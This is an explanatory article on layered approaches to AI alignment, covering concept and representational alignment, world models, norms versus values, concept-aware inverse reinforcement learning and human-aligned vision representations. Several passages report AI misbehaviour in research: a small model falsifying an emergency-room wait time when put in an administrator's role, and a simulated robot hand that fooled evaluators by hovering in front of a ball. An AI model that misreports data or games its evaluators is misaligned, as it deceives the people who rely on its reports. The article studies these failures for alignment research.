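# Layered approaches to aligning general AI agents with human representations, knowledge and values

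## What it means to align an agent in layers

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides this problem into a technical part, which is how to encode values in an agent so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and a normative part, which is deciding which values it would be right to encode. Layered approaches belong mostly to the technical part. They share the idea that an agent needs other things in common with people before it can share their values, above all a similar way of sorting the world into things and a working knowledge of how those things behave. There is no standard set of layers, and most authors address only one or two.

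Suppose a parent asks a household robot to tidy a room where a child has fallen asleep on the floor under a blanket. The robot may mistake the covered child for a heap of laundry and pick her up. This is an error of representation, the internal form in which a mind or model encodes things, including which things it treats as similar. Or the robot may recognise the child but pull a toy box out from under a tower of wooden blocks without foreseeing that the tower will fall and wake her. This is an error of knowledge, in this case the kind of knowledge about objects that infants acquire early and that psychologists call core knowledge. Or the robot may recognise the child, correctly predict that the vacuum cleaner will wake her, and start vacuuming anyway, because the way it chooses actions doesn't take into account the household's rule about quiet during naps.

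The parent hears a crying child in every case, but the remedies differ. A stricter rule about naps won't help a robot that mistakes the child for laundry, because the robot never applies the rule.

### The dependency argument

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and machines need to share the concepts with which they understand the world before anyone can attempt to align their values. Spelled out, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

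1. Values are about things. To value a child's sleep is to prefer situations in which she sleeps to situations in which something wakes her.
2. An agent can apply a value only to things that its own representation of the situation picks out.
3. An agent may carve up the world differently from people, so that nothing in its representation corresponds to "sleeping child".
4. Therefore nobody can give human values to such an agent directly. Someone must first bring its categories closer to ours or find a translation between them.

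An agent also needs knowledge, because many values bear on an action through its consequences, and an agent that cannot predict those consequences cannot apply the values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that even if people could specify their intentions precisely, an agent whose actions have consequences would still need an accurate model of its situation.

Rane and colleagues illustrate the argument with a child and an adult dividing juice. Young children believe that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The child and the adult may therefore fail to agree on a fair division although both want equal shares. Rane and colleagues attribute this to the child lacking the concept of volume, but it could as easily be called a lack of physical knowledge, and the two lower layers are often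 this hard to tell apart. Rane and colleagues also give machine examples, including an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. If a system with that concept were told to protect wolves, it would protect snow.

*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on representational alignment, the degree to which the internal representations of two systems agree. Researchers often measure it by presenting the same pictures or words to both systems, working out how similar each pair is for each system, and comparing the two sets of similarities. Systems with very different representations can produce identical behaviour, just as the sorting algorithms quicksort and bubblesort return the same list through different steps. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that matching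 representations are neither necessary for matching outputs nor enough to guarantee them, although a system's early representations constrain what it will learn to output.

This leaves the option of translation in step 4, on which Takahashi (2026) builds a theory in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*. People notice different things in the same event, one seeing a safety risk where another sees a civil-rights issue, so Takahashi does not ask for a single shared representation. In this theory, alignment means that each party can process the other's representations, with an explicit account of what the translation loses. Closer matching may still be useful. Wynn and Sucholutsky (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, report that agents with more human-like representations explore more safely and generalise better while learning human value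 judgments. This is evidence that the lower layer helps, but it does not show that values depend on it.

At most, the argument shows that the lower layers, representations and knowledge, are necessary for alignment. They are not sufficient, because a burglar can understand what a sleeping child is and know which floorboards creak, and still rob the house.

### General agents and world models

The argument matters most for a general agent, an AI system that takes actions to pursue many kinds of goals in many settings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define such an agent formally in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal may be a chain of sub-goals to reach in order, and its depth is the length of that chain. The agent meets their standard if, for every goal up to some depth *n*, its chance of success is at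 least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate.

A world model is an agent's internal model of how the world works, which it can use to predict the effects of events and actions. Richens and colleagues define it as an approximation, within some bounded error, of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A robot that has registered the position of every block in a room has a representation of the room, but it has a world model only if it can also predict which blocks will fall when it moves a box. The term is also used more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models.

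Richens and colleagues proved that any agent meeting their standard for goals of more than one step must have learned a world model, whatever its design or training. The proof shows how to reconstruct the model from the agent's choices. One gives the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways. Because the agent is competent, the way it picks carries information about which is more likely to succeed, and a series of such choices yields an estimate of *P*. The error of that estimate is at most

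$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a flawless agent and an outcome with a true probability of one half, the bound is 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.01 at depth 5,001. In a toy experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the reconstruction worked well on average even though the trained agents failed completely at some goals. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments the agent sees only in part, and to less general agents.

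A competent general agent will therefore have some version of the knowledge layer whether or not anyone sets out to build it. However, the guarantee is weak for rare events. For an outcome with a probability of 1%, such as a bookcase that topples once in a hundred pulls, the error bound at depth 51 is about two percentage points, so the agent may have missed the possibility altogether. The theorem also takes the list of possible states as given, so it does not establish whether the agent divides the world as people do, or what happens to its goals if that list changes. An accurate world model also helps an agent to pursue any well-defined objective, good or bad.

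### Three meanings of "layered"

In the dependency argument, "layered" means that each layer logically depends on those below it, so a fault in a lower layer spreads upwards. Other authors use the word, or the idea behind it, for an order of training or for a set of independent safeguards.

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict large amounts of text, then post-train it with examples and feedback to shape its behaviour. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) summarises earlier work on small open models in which a broad comprehension of morality formed during pretraining, while post-training added a thin control for refusing harmful requests. The order of training need not match the logical order of the layers, because pretraining text mixes the names of objects, facts about falling and moral judgments, and the model learns from them all at once.

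Defence in depth layers several independent safeguards so that some still hold when others fail. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes to see how far the techniques' failures overlap. The overlap matters because techniques that all fail under the same conditions protect no better than one of them alone.

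How reliable a layered system is depends on which meaning of "layered" applies. Suppose three components each work 90% of the time, independently of one another. If any one of them is enough to prevent harm, all three fail together only once in a thousand cases. If each depends on the one below, all three must work, and the whole succeeds only about 73% of the time. A stack of dependent layers is therefore less reliable than any one of its layers, and calling it "layered" should not reassure readers the way the term does in safety engineering.

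*A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (Hou and Green, 2023) and *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) use similar language for a different idea. Their levels are levels of society, such as the individual, the organisation, the nation and the world.

### Knowing values and acting on them

The robot in the example may correctly predict that the parents will object to vacuuming during the nap. That prediction is knowledge about people, so it belongs with the robot's other knowledge. The layer of norms and values determines whether the prediction affects what the robot does.

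Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten language models a standard questionnaire on ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, and then had them choose between courses of action in 3,000 situations drawn from Reddit. The values in the models' questionnaire answers correlated only weakly (0.32) with the values expressed in their choices. The correlation for the 47 people in the comparison was 0.41. Since people score almost as low, some of the gap between stated values and choices may come from the difference between questionnaires and dilemmas, and the result is hard to read as a defect specific to machines.

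Reblitz-Richardson ran a tighter test, which judged the model's actions against its own verdict on the same case. One of the 248 scenarios concerns Dana, a hospital administrator whose job depends on a bonus for keeping average emergency-room waits below thirty minutes. The true average is thirty-eight. When asked what Dana should do, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently chose the honest entry, but when placed in Dana's position, it entered twenty-nine minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

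The model acted against its own judgment in about one in five of the scenarios selected for mixed or contradictory behaviour, compared with one in ten without the pressure. It could reason before judging but had to act by giving a single letter, which causes some mismatch even without pressure, so this baseline is needed. The difference between the two rates is borderline statistically significant when counting majority choices. It is smaller (about five percentage points) but clearer in the probabilities the model assigned to the options.

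Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also showed a gap between moral judgment and action, but Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 post-trained from the same Llama-3.1 weights, showed no gap that the test could detect. Because the two models share the same pretraining, Reblitz-Richardson concludes that pretraining does not determine whether a model acts on its moral judgment. These are small models choosing from fixed sets of options, but the problem does not seem confined to them. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the gap between knowing and doing widens sharply once models operate as autonomous agents and face conflicting goals or social pressure.

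### Norms and values

A norm is a rule of conduct that a community shares and enforces. A value is what a person or agent treats as worth pursuing or protecting, whether or not a community enforces it. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, turn the contrast into a computational one: norms are conditions to fulfil, and values are objectives to pursue. An action either complies with an applicable norm or violates it, while it can promote a value to a greater or lesser degree. In their basic model the agent in state *s* chooses

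$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_{a} v(s,a) \quad \text{subject to } (s,a) \in AR$$

where *v* measures how far an action promotes the value and *AR* is the acceptable region, the set of actions that the norms leave open. "No vacuuming during naps" takes vacuuming out of the region, and the robot then looks for the best way to tidy among the actions that remain. If the norms rule out every action, they are in conflict and somebody has to decide which prevails. A programmer can rewrite a norm as a heavy penalty, or a value as a minimum threshold, but Sileno and Zurek warn that such reformulations are not interchangeable in practice.

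Norms are usually easier to check than values. Anyone can hear whether the vacuum cleaner is running, but finding out whether the child is rested takes longer. Sileno and Zurek therefore expect a newcomer to a community to meet its norms first and learn later which values they serve. They also distinguish following a norm from endorsing it, and a test of behaviour alone may miss the difference. In hard cases an agent needs the values too, because a robot that has learned only the rule will keep tidying quietly even if a pipe bursts during the nap.

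Reblitz-Richardson found something close to this failure. In the two models with a gap, reasoning about the stakes before acting moved choices back towards the model's own judgment. But in scenarios where obeying a written approval rule would harm an absent third party, the same kind of reasoning moved OLMo-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B towards obeying the rule and away from protecting the third party.

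Four questions help in judging any layered proposal. Which layers does it cover, and which does it take ready-made from elsewhere, such as a pretrained language model? Is the order of the layers justified or assumed? What was tested? Good scores on every layer are not evidence that one supports another. Showing that would require a comparison with an agent whose lower layer is missing or damaged. Finally, does the proposal fail within a layer, or where one layer is supposed to depend on another?

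## Inferring what people want when they see the situation differently

A person's behaviour is evidence of what they value, but an observer who doesn't know how the person sees the situation can misread it. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, illustrate this with Alice, who wants a cup of coffee. She strongly prefers a small bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through a building. The building is unlocked, but Alice doesn't realise this, so she gets her coffee at the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows the way through will conclude that she prefers fast food. Rane and colleagues formalised this problem and tested it on simulated agents and on people, which makes their paper the most explicit attempt to show that errors in a lower layer spread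 to values.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a formal rule that scores states or actions, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Developers use it when they cannot write down the reward function. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) is in Google Maps. Researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

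IRL describes a task by its possible states, the available actions, a transition function *T* and a reward function *R*. The transition function, also called the dynamics, gives the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes rewards count for less the later they arrive. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Given a trajectory ζ, the sequence of states and actions that the observer has watched, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate reward function:

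$$P(R \mid \zeta) = \frac{P(\zeta \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(\zeta)}, \qquad P(\zeta \mid R) = \prod_{t} \pi^{\beta}_{(R,T)}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The second formula multiplies the probabilities of the person's individual choices. Its policy is the best one for reward *R* under dynamics *T*, with some randomness, set by β, to allow for small mistakes. The problem for Alice is that standard IRL assumes she plans with the true dynamics *T*, in which she can walk through the unlocked building.

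This kind of error may not matter to a developer who only wants to imitate people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, distinguish imitation from preference elicitation, which aims to find out what a person wants. A navigation app that assumed drivers disliked a shortcut they didn't know about could predict their routes very well and still never tell them about it.

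### Construals

A construal is the simplified version of a task with which a person plans. Mark Ho, one of the authors of the 2023 paper, had earlier helped to develop a theory of how people choose their simplifications, called value-guided construal. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) gives its central formula as

$$VOR(c) = U(c) - C(c)$$

where the value of representing the task through construal *c* is the usefulness *U* of planning with it, minus the mental cost *C*, which researchers usually take to be the number of objects included. In an example from Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, a driver wants to overtake a car while another car is in the passing lane and a third is parked beside the road. Leaving out the parked car saves effort and doesn't change the best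 plan. Leaving out the car in the passing lane could cause a crash, so the theory predicts that the driver will attend to the two moving cars and ignore the parked one.

A simplified picture is therefore not necessarily a defect. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) connects the theory to research on artificial agents whose world models are inaccurate but still good enough for planning. However, the formula alone does not predict Alice's mistake, because a route to her favourite bakery would be worth representing. To account for such cases, Banerjee and colleagues add a bias term, which represents a person's tendency to notice or overlook certain kinds of object regardless of their usefulness. For example, a driver from southern California may have learned to ignore ice.

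Rane and colleagues write the dynamics that the person plans with as *T̃* and infer them together with the reward:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \;\propto\; P(R, \tilde{T}) \prod_{t} \pi^{\beta}_{(R,\tilde{T})}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every pair of reward and dynamics, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. The observer now compares combinations, such as "prefers the bakery and thinks the building is locked" and "prefers fast food and knows the way through". To find how probable it is that Alice has a particular reward, the observer adds up the probabilities of all combinations with that reward.

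In these formulas, the person and the observer share the same states and actions, and differ only in where they think each action leads. Rane and colleagues speak of concepts, but they formalise something closer to a difference in knowledge than a difference in representation. Most of their everyday examples also involve missing knowledge, such as a person who doesn't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible, or a driver who changes lanes without seeing the car in the blind spot. The model doesn't cover the harder case, in which an agent has no category for "sleeping child".

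### How large the error can be

To show what is at stake, Rane and colleagues borrow a result from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. It limits the performance gap, the difference in total reward between a policy learned with the construal taken into account and one learned without it. The gap is at most

$$\frac{\gamma \cdot |R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \cdot \max_{s,a} \left\lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a) \right\rVert_1$$

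Here |*R*|max is the largest reward or penalty available in a single step. The last factor, the L1 distance, adds up the absolute differences between the true and construed probabilities of each next state, for whichever state and action make the sum largest. If a person underestimates the chance of one outcome by five percentage points and overestimates another by the same amount, the distance is 0.1. With γ = 0.9 and |*R*|max = 1, the bound is then 0.9 ÷ 0.01 × 0.1 = 9. An agent can earn at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 in total under these conditions, so a small misunderstanding could in principle lose it nearly all of that reward.

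However, the actual harm can be much smaller than the bound. Viano and colleagues give an example with three states in which the gap is exactly γ/(1 − γ) times the distance. With the same numbers, the gap is 0.9, a tenth of the bound. The bound doesn't help in Alice's case. She is certain that a door is locked when it is certainly open, so the distance is 2 and the bound is 180, but the best and worst possible totals are only 20 apart.

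The borrowed result also fits the new setting imperfectly. Viano and colleagues proved it for a demonstrator who acts in a physically different environment, such as the driver of a car that handles differently from the learner's. Alice acts in the same city as everyone else but plans with a different picture of it. The two cases are equivalent as long as she never runs into something she has overlooked, but they differ for a driver who hasn't noticed ice on the road, because the car will slip on it anyway.

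Other theoretical work supports the general worry more directly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that nearly all models of how rewards produce behaviour fail if they contain the wrong transition function. Its test was strict, because the inferred reward function had to have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one or rank policies in exactly the same order. Skalse and Abate instead measured the distance between reward functions, and still found that very mild errors in the assumed model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that none of the three most common models tolerates even a slightly wrong transition function.

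This is compatible with the bound, which shrinks towards zero as the misunderstanding gets smaller, because the two results concern different quantities. Viano and colleagues measure how well the learned policy performs in the learner's own environment, whereas Skalse and Abate measure how well the learned reward function ranks all policies. A reward function can lead to nearly the right behaviour in one environment and still rank other policies badly. The ranking matters more for a general agent, which would carry what it has learned about people's values into new situations.

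Viano and colleagues offer an alternative to modelling the person's beliefs. They train the learner against an imaginary opponent that sometimes takes over and makes the worst available move, so that it finds behaviour that works under a range of dynamics. In grid worlds, this method outperformed standard IRL as the mismatch grew, but sometimes did slightly worse when the mismatch was small. They advise giving the opponent a share of control equal to about half the distance between the two sets of dynamics. If a door is believed to be locked but is really open, this rule would put the opponent in control all the time, and the learner would learn nothing useful.

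### The maze experiment

Rane and colleagues turned the bakery story into a set of mazes. Each maze contains a pink goal, a yellow goal and several blue blocks, each three squares by three. Dark blue squares are impassable, like locked buildings, but some blocks contain light blue squares, called notches, which a person can walk through. A demonstrator who overlooks the notches walks around the whole block.

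The experiment used three mazes and four scenarios, which combined the two possible preferences (pink or yellow) with the two possible construals (aware of notches or not). In the hard scenario the demonstrator prefers pink but doesn't understand notches. She goes to the pink goal in the first maze, where she can reach it without a notch. In the other two mazes she would have to go through a notch to reach pink, so she settles for yellow.

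From these three trips, the standard IRL model inferred with confidence that she preferred yellow. The joint model correctly inferred that she preferred pink, although she had gone there only once. A simplified calculation that leaves out people's exact routes shows how this is possible. Suppose that people who believe they can reach both goals choose their favourite 90% of the time.

| Preference and construal | Pink in maze 1 | Yellow in maze 2 | Yellow in maze 3 | All three |
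|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink, sees notches | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Prefers yellow, sees notches | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Prefers pink, misses notches | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Prefers yellow, misses notches | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

A standard model includes only the first two rows and gives a 90% probability that she prefers yellow. A joint model that starts with all four rows equally likely gives an 83% probability that she prefers pink. If she missed the notches, she had no choice on the trips to yellow, so only the first maze is evidence of her preference.

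Rane and colleagues also showed the trajectories to 100 people and asked whether the demonstrator realised that she could walk through notches and whether she preferred the pink goal. In the hard scenario, 70% identified the preference correctly (guessing would give 50%), compared with 98 to 99% in the other three scenarios. Participants' judgments of preference correlated at 0.970 with the joint model's and at 0.757 with the reward-only model's.

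The correlations add little to this result. Each compares only four pairs of numbers, one per scenario, and the difference between the models comes mainly from the hard scenario, which the reward-only model got wrong. The 70% figure is more informative, but the instructions had told participants that each person picks their preferred goal if they think it is accessible, and that a goal may seem inaccessible to someone who isn't paying attention to notches. These are the main assumptions of the joint model. The study shows that most people can reason about another person's construal when prompted, but it doesn't show how often they do so unprompted.

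The simulations show that ignoring a construal can reverse an inferred preference. But the reward-only model did about as well as the joint one whenever the demonstrator understood notches, so the simulations don't establish the general claim in the paper's title, that aligning concepts is a prerequisite for aligning values. The joint model also had an easy task, because the researchers had specified which feature people might overlook. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that such a hard-coded list would clearly be insufficient in the real world, where a person might overlook countless things.

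### Arguments from philosophy and psychology

The companion paper, *Concept Alignment* (2024), addresses the deeper differences that the mazes leave out. Rane and colleagues draw on the philosophy of science, which calls two frameworks incommensurable if neither can be used to assess the other's claims. An Aristotelian physicist and a Newtonian physicist both use the word "motion", but the first wants to explain changes in the qualities of things and the second the paths of projectiles. They may not even agree on which questions are worth pursuing. Their different concepts give them different goals, and there is no missing fact, like an overlooked door in a maze, for an observer to point out.

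Shared words can hide such differences. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and anything the linguist observes will fit all three. Rane and colleagues conclude that fluent use of language is not enough to show that a system like ChatGPT uses words with the same meanings as people do.

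Quine's argument also applies to two people, yet people manage to cooperate. Rane and colleagues accept that human concepts differ, as when one person thinks of a sweet red apple and another of a tart green one. They propose that a machine should share at least as much of a concept as people can reasonably expect of one another. Developmental psychology could supply the details, such as the age at which children recognise an apple, know how it feels to bite one and use the word correctly. This standard is more attainable than identical concepts, but it weakens the claim that aligning values requires aligning concepts, since it implies that people can align their values well enough with concepts that only partly match.

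The paper also considers how the match could arise. According to the psychologist Susan Carey, children first learn some words as near-empty placeholders and gradually fill them with meaning. Rane and colleagues see a parallel in PaLM-E, a robotics model that starts from a language model's representations of words and enriches them with sensory data. They add that people keep adjusting their concepts to one another in conversation. They also criticise reinforcement learning from human feedback for working only on behaviour. In this method, people rank a system's outputs and developers train it towards the preferred ones. It is unclear whether such training changes the system's concepts at all.

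### The identifiability objection

An observer who tries to infer both what someone wants and how they see the world faces a mathematical version of Quine's problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which covers everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including biases and false beliefs. A construal would be part of the planner. A pair fits the person's policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that makes the pair fit, such as one that produces π whatever the reward. Even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.

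Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour fails too, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and acts by fixed habit, and another is that they are perfectly rational and want only to do exactly what they do. Each requires little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing both the planner and the reward in a sensible explanation also gives another that is about as simple. For example, someone who walks to the bakery every morning could like it and plan well, or hate it and be consistently terrible at getting what they want.

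These results depend on measuring simplicity by the length of a computer program in a reasonable programming language. The argument that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones is informal. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as a reasonable decision, and that these cannot come from observation alone.

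The joint model of Rane and colleagues already contains such assumptions. It assumes that people plan almost optimally given their construal, which excludes the absurd explanations, and it considers only two construals. With more construals to choose from, the behaviour of even near-optimal planners becomes ambiguous again. Rawat and Rust count 300 independent numbers in the behaviour of a person in a maze of 100 squares with four possible moves, but 40,301 in the rewards, believed dynamics and discount factor behind it. Economists usually fix one part to infer another. In a study of professional tennis players, researchers assumed that servers want to win the game and inferred their beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. More often, economists infer the rewards by assuming that people's beliefs about the dynamics are correct, which fails for Alice.

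Watching a person in several situations helps if the situations are the right ones. In the simplified calculation above, the probability that the demonstrator prefers pink falls from 83% to 36% if the observer sees only the second and third mazes. The first maze, where overlooking notches makes no difference, provides the decisive evidence. The result also depends on the observer's starting assumptions. An observer who believes that only one person in a hundred overlooks notches would give pink a probability of only 18% after watching all three trips.

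An observer could also tell Alice that the building is unlocked and see where she goes. This is probably the best method in practice, and it fits the emphasis on conversation in *Concept Alignment*. It doesn't strictly escape the objection, because Alice's reaction is also behaviour, and the observer must still assume that her informed choice reflects what she wants. But few people would dispute that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves infer that people must share assumptions of this sort, because people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes.

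Even if the objection is right, an observer who ignores construals can still get a person's values wrong. But the objection weakens the idea that the layers can be completed in order, concepts first and values afterwards. To conclude that Alice has overlooked the door, the observer must already assume something about what she would do if she knew of it. At least where behaviour is the evidence, the observer relies partly on assumptions about a person's values to infer their concepts, as well as the reverse.

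### Beyond mazes

Banerjee, Ho and colleagues have since extended the approach from mazes to simulated driving. They began with a simple grid in which a car must reach a goal while avoiding traffic cones, parked cars and patches of ice. They simulated a driver that tended to ignore ice and gave 100 of its trips to a standard IRL method, which could fit them only by adding a bonus for driving on ice. The resulting policy was more erratic than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also largely avoided one of two ice patches that the original driver had crossed about equally often.

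This failure occurs partly because the method had few reward functions to choose from. Rawat and Rust point out that a reward equal to each action's log probability reproduces any pattern of choices perfectly. But because such a reward only restates the behaviour, there is no reason to expect it to predict well once the ice has melted.

Banerjee and colleagues also tried to recover the biases of 1,000 simulated drivers in the same grid world, and did well for ice and cones but less well for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers attend to parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias barely shows in their behaviour.

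The team then used ten real traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, in which the surrounding vehicles followed their recorded paths. Each of 215 simulated drivers attended to only one other vehicle, chosen partly by three biases concerning its relative motion. The method reliably recovered these biases from 80 trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving, which shows that the calculation is feasible in realistic traffic. But the method was given the reward function, as in the tennis study, so the joint inference of values and construals remains untested at this scale. The drivers were also simulated with the same model of attention that the method used to interpret them, and human drivers may not fit that model.

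*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies a similar idea to human feedback. In an early experiment by other researchers, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and rewarded it. If the developers had known what the evaluators believed, they could have attributed the reward to grasping the ball instead of hovering in front of it.

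Lang and Forré represent what an evaluator believes about an observation *o* as a list of features, such as "the ball was grasped", each with a strength ε. The evaluator's feedback is the sum of these strengths, weighted by how much the evaluator likes each feature:

$$G_{\mathcal{O}}(o) = \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} [\varepsilon(o)](\omega) \cdot R_{\Omega}(\omega)$$

In this model, unlike the maze model, the evaluator has a set of features, Ω, that need not match the states the machine uses, so the model also covers the representation layer. Lang and Forré prove that if the beliefs behind the feedback are varied enough, the feedback determines the evaluator's values for everything that can happen in the environment. For example, if every apparent grasp in the videos also looks gentle, the developers cannot tell from praise which of the two the evaluator likes, so they need a video of a rough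 grasp.

The proof assumes that the developers know the evaluator's beliefs and feedback exactly. Nobody has a full list of the features people use, but Lang and Forré show that a substitute will do if its features can be translated linearly into the evaluator's in a way that respects the evaluator's beliefs. They suggest building the substitute from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, but have not tested whether any existing model's representations are close enough to people's for this to work.

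## Training models to group things as people do

Researchers can measure how close a model's representations are to people's, and some have trained models to bring them closer. For a layered approach, closer representations matter if they make human values easier to learn or an agent's behaviour safer.

### Measuring representational alignment

A model represents a picture or a sentence as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Nobody can read the matching list from a person's head, so researchers compare similarities instead. Suppose people and a model rate how similar three actions are: stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride, and buying a coffee at a café.

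| Pair | People (0–100) | Rank | Model (0–1) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a quarter, not paying for the taxi | 80 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Not paying for the taxi, buying coffee | 30 | 2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Stealing a quarter, buying coffee | 10 | 3 | 0.4 | 3 |

In this invented example, people group the two kinds of theft together. The model gives its highest rating to the taxi and the coffee, perhaps because both descriptions are about paying for a service.

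Written out in full, each set of ratings is a similarity matrix with three rows and three columns. The diagonal compares each action with itself and the lower half repeats the upper half, so researchers keep only the entries above the diagonal. They usually compare these with Spearman's rank correlation, which for *m* pairs without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The differences here are 1, 1 and 0, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (3 × 8) = 0.5. It would be 1 if the model ranked the pairs in the same order as people and −1 if it reversed the order. Because only the order counts, it doesn't matter that people and the model use different scales. Three pairs are far too few for a real study, since they allow only four possible results (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1). Fifty actions give 1,225 pairs.

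Researchers can ask a language model for similarity ratings or calculate them from the distances between its embeddings. Many studies give people an easier task than rating, which is to pick the odd one out of three pictures. The choice implies that the other two are the most similar pair.

Models that are better at recognizing objects often agree less with human similarity judgments, according to the 2023 review by Muttenthaler and colleagues.

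### Aligning vision models

A system that can identify hundreds of makes of car may still miss what a car has in common with an airplane, although both are large vehicles made mainly of metal (Google DeepMind, 2025). In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) found that vision models captured the similarities among closely related things, such as breeds of dog, but much less of the broader groupings people see, such as dogs and fish both being animals. One standard model placed pictures of lizards close to pictures of plants and fruit with a similar texture, colour or background.

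To correct this, the team started from THINGS, a public collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people made about pictures of 1,854 objects. A model's embeddings imply a choice too. If *S* is the similarity of two embeddings, the probability that the model pairs pictures *a* and *b* out of the triplet *i*, *j*, *k* is

$$P(a,b) = \frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}$$

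For example, if a model gives a similarity of 2 to a lizard and a leaf, 1 to the lizard and a dog, and 0 to the dog and the leaf, it has a 67% chance of pairing the lizard with the leaf and a 24% chance of pairing the lizard with the dog. Most people would presumably pair the two animals.

Muttenthaler and colleagues took a large pretrained model as a "teacher" and learned a single linear transformation, applied to all its image embeddings, to make its choices match people's. They penalised large changes to preserve the teacher's finer distinctions. They also trained it on estimates of how divided people were over each triplet, so that its uncertainty would match theirs. They then used the teacher to label ten million new triplets of photographs and fine-tuned other models on those labels.

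They tested the results on new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. Guessing would give 33%.

| Kind of triplet | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The models could score higher than people because the test compares each answer with the majority's, and individuals often disagree with the majority. Two of Google's Gemini models from 2025, which process both language and images, did about as well as the better vision models had done before the training, so learning from language hadn't closed the gap by itself.

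The new representations also improved the models' performance in 32 of 40 cases where they had to learn each category from a single labelled picture. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify but people don't.

The ten million judgments came from a model imitating people, so its errors could have passed to the models trained on them. To check this, Muttenthaler and colleagues asked people about cases where an aligned model disagreed with one without human-aligned training. Every participant agreed more often with the aligned model. Better grouping might keep a household robot from mistaking a sleeping child for laundry, but the researchers did not test whether it makes any value easier to learn.

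### Learning values from feedback

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths did test this for agents that learn a person's values by acting and receiving feedback. Such an agent should do as little harm as possible while it learns. If its owner scolds it for stealing candy, it should also avoid similar actions without trying each one. Which actions it treats as similar depends on its representation.

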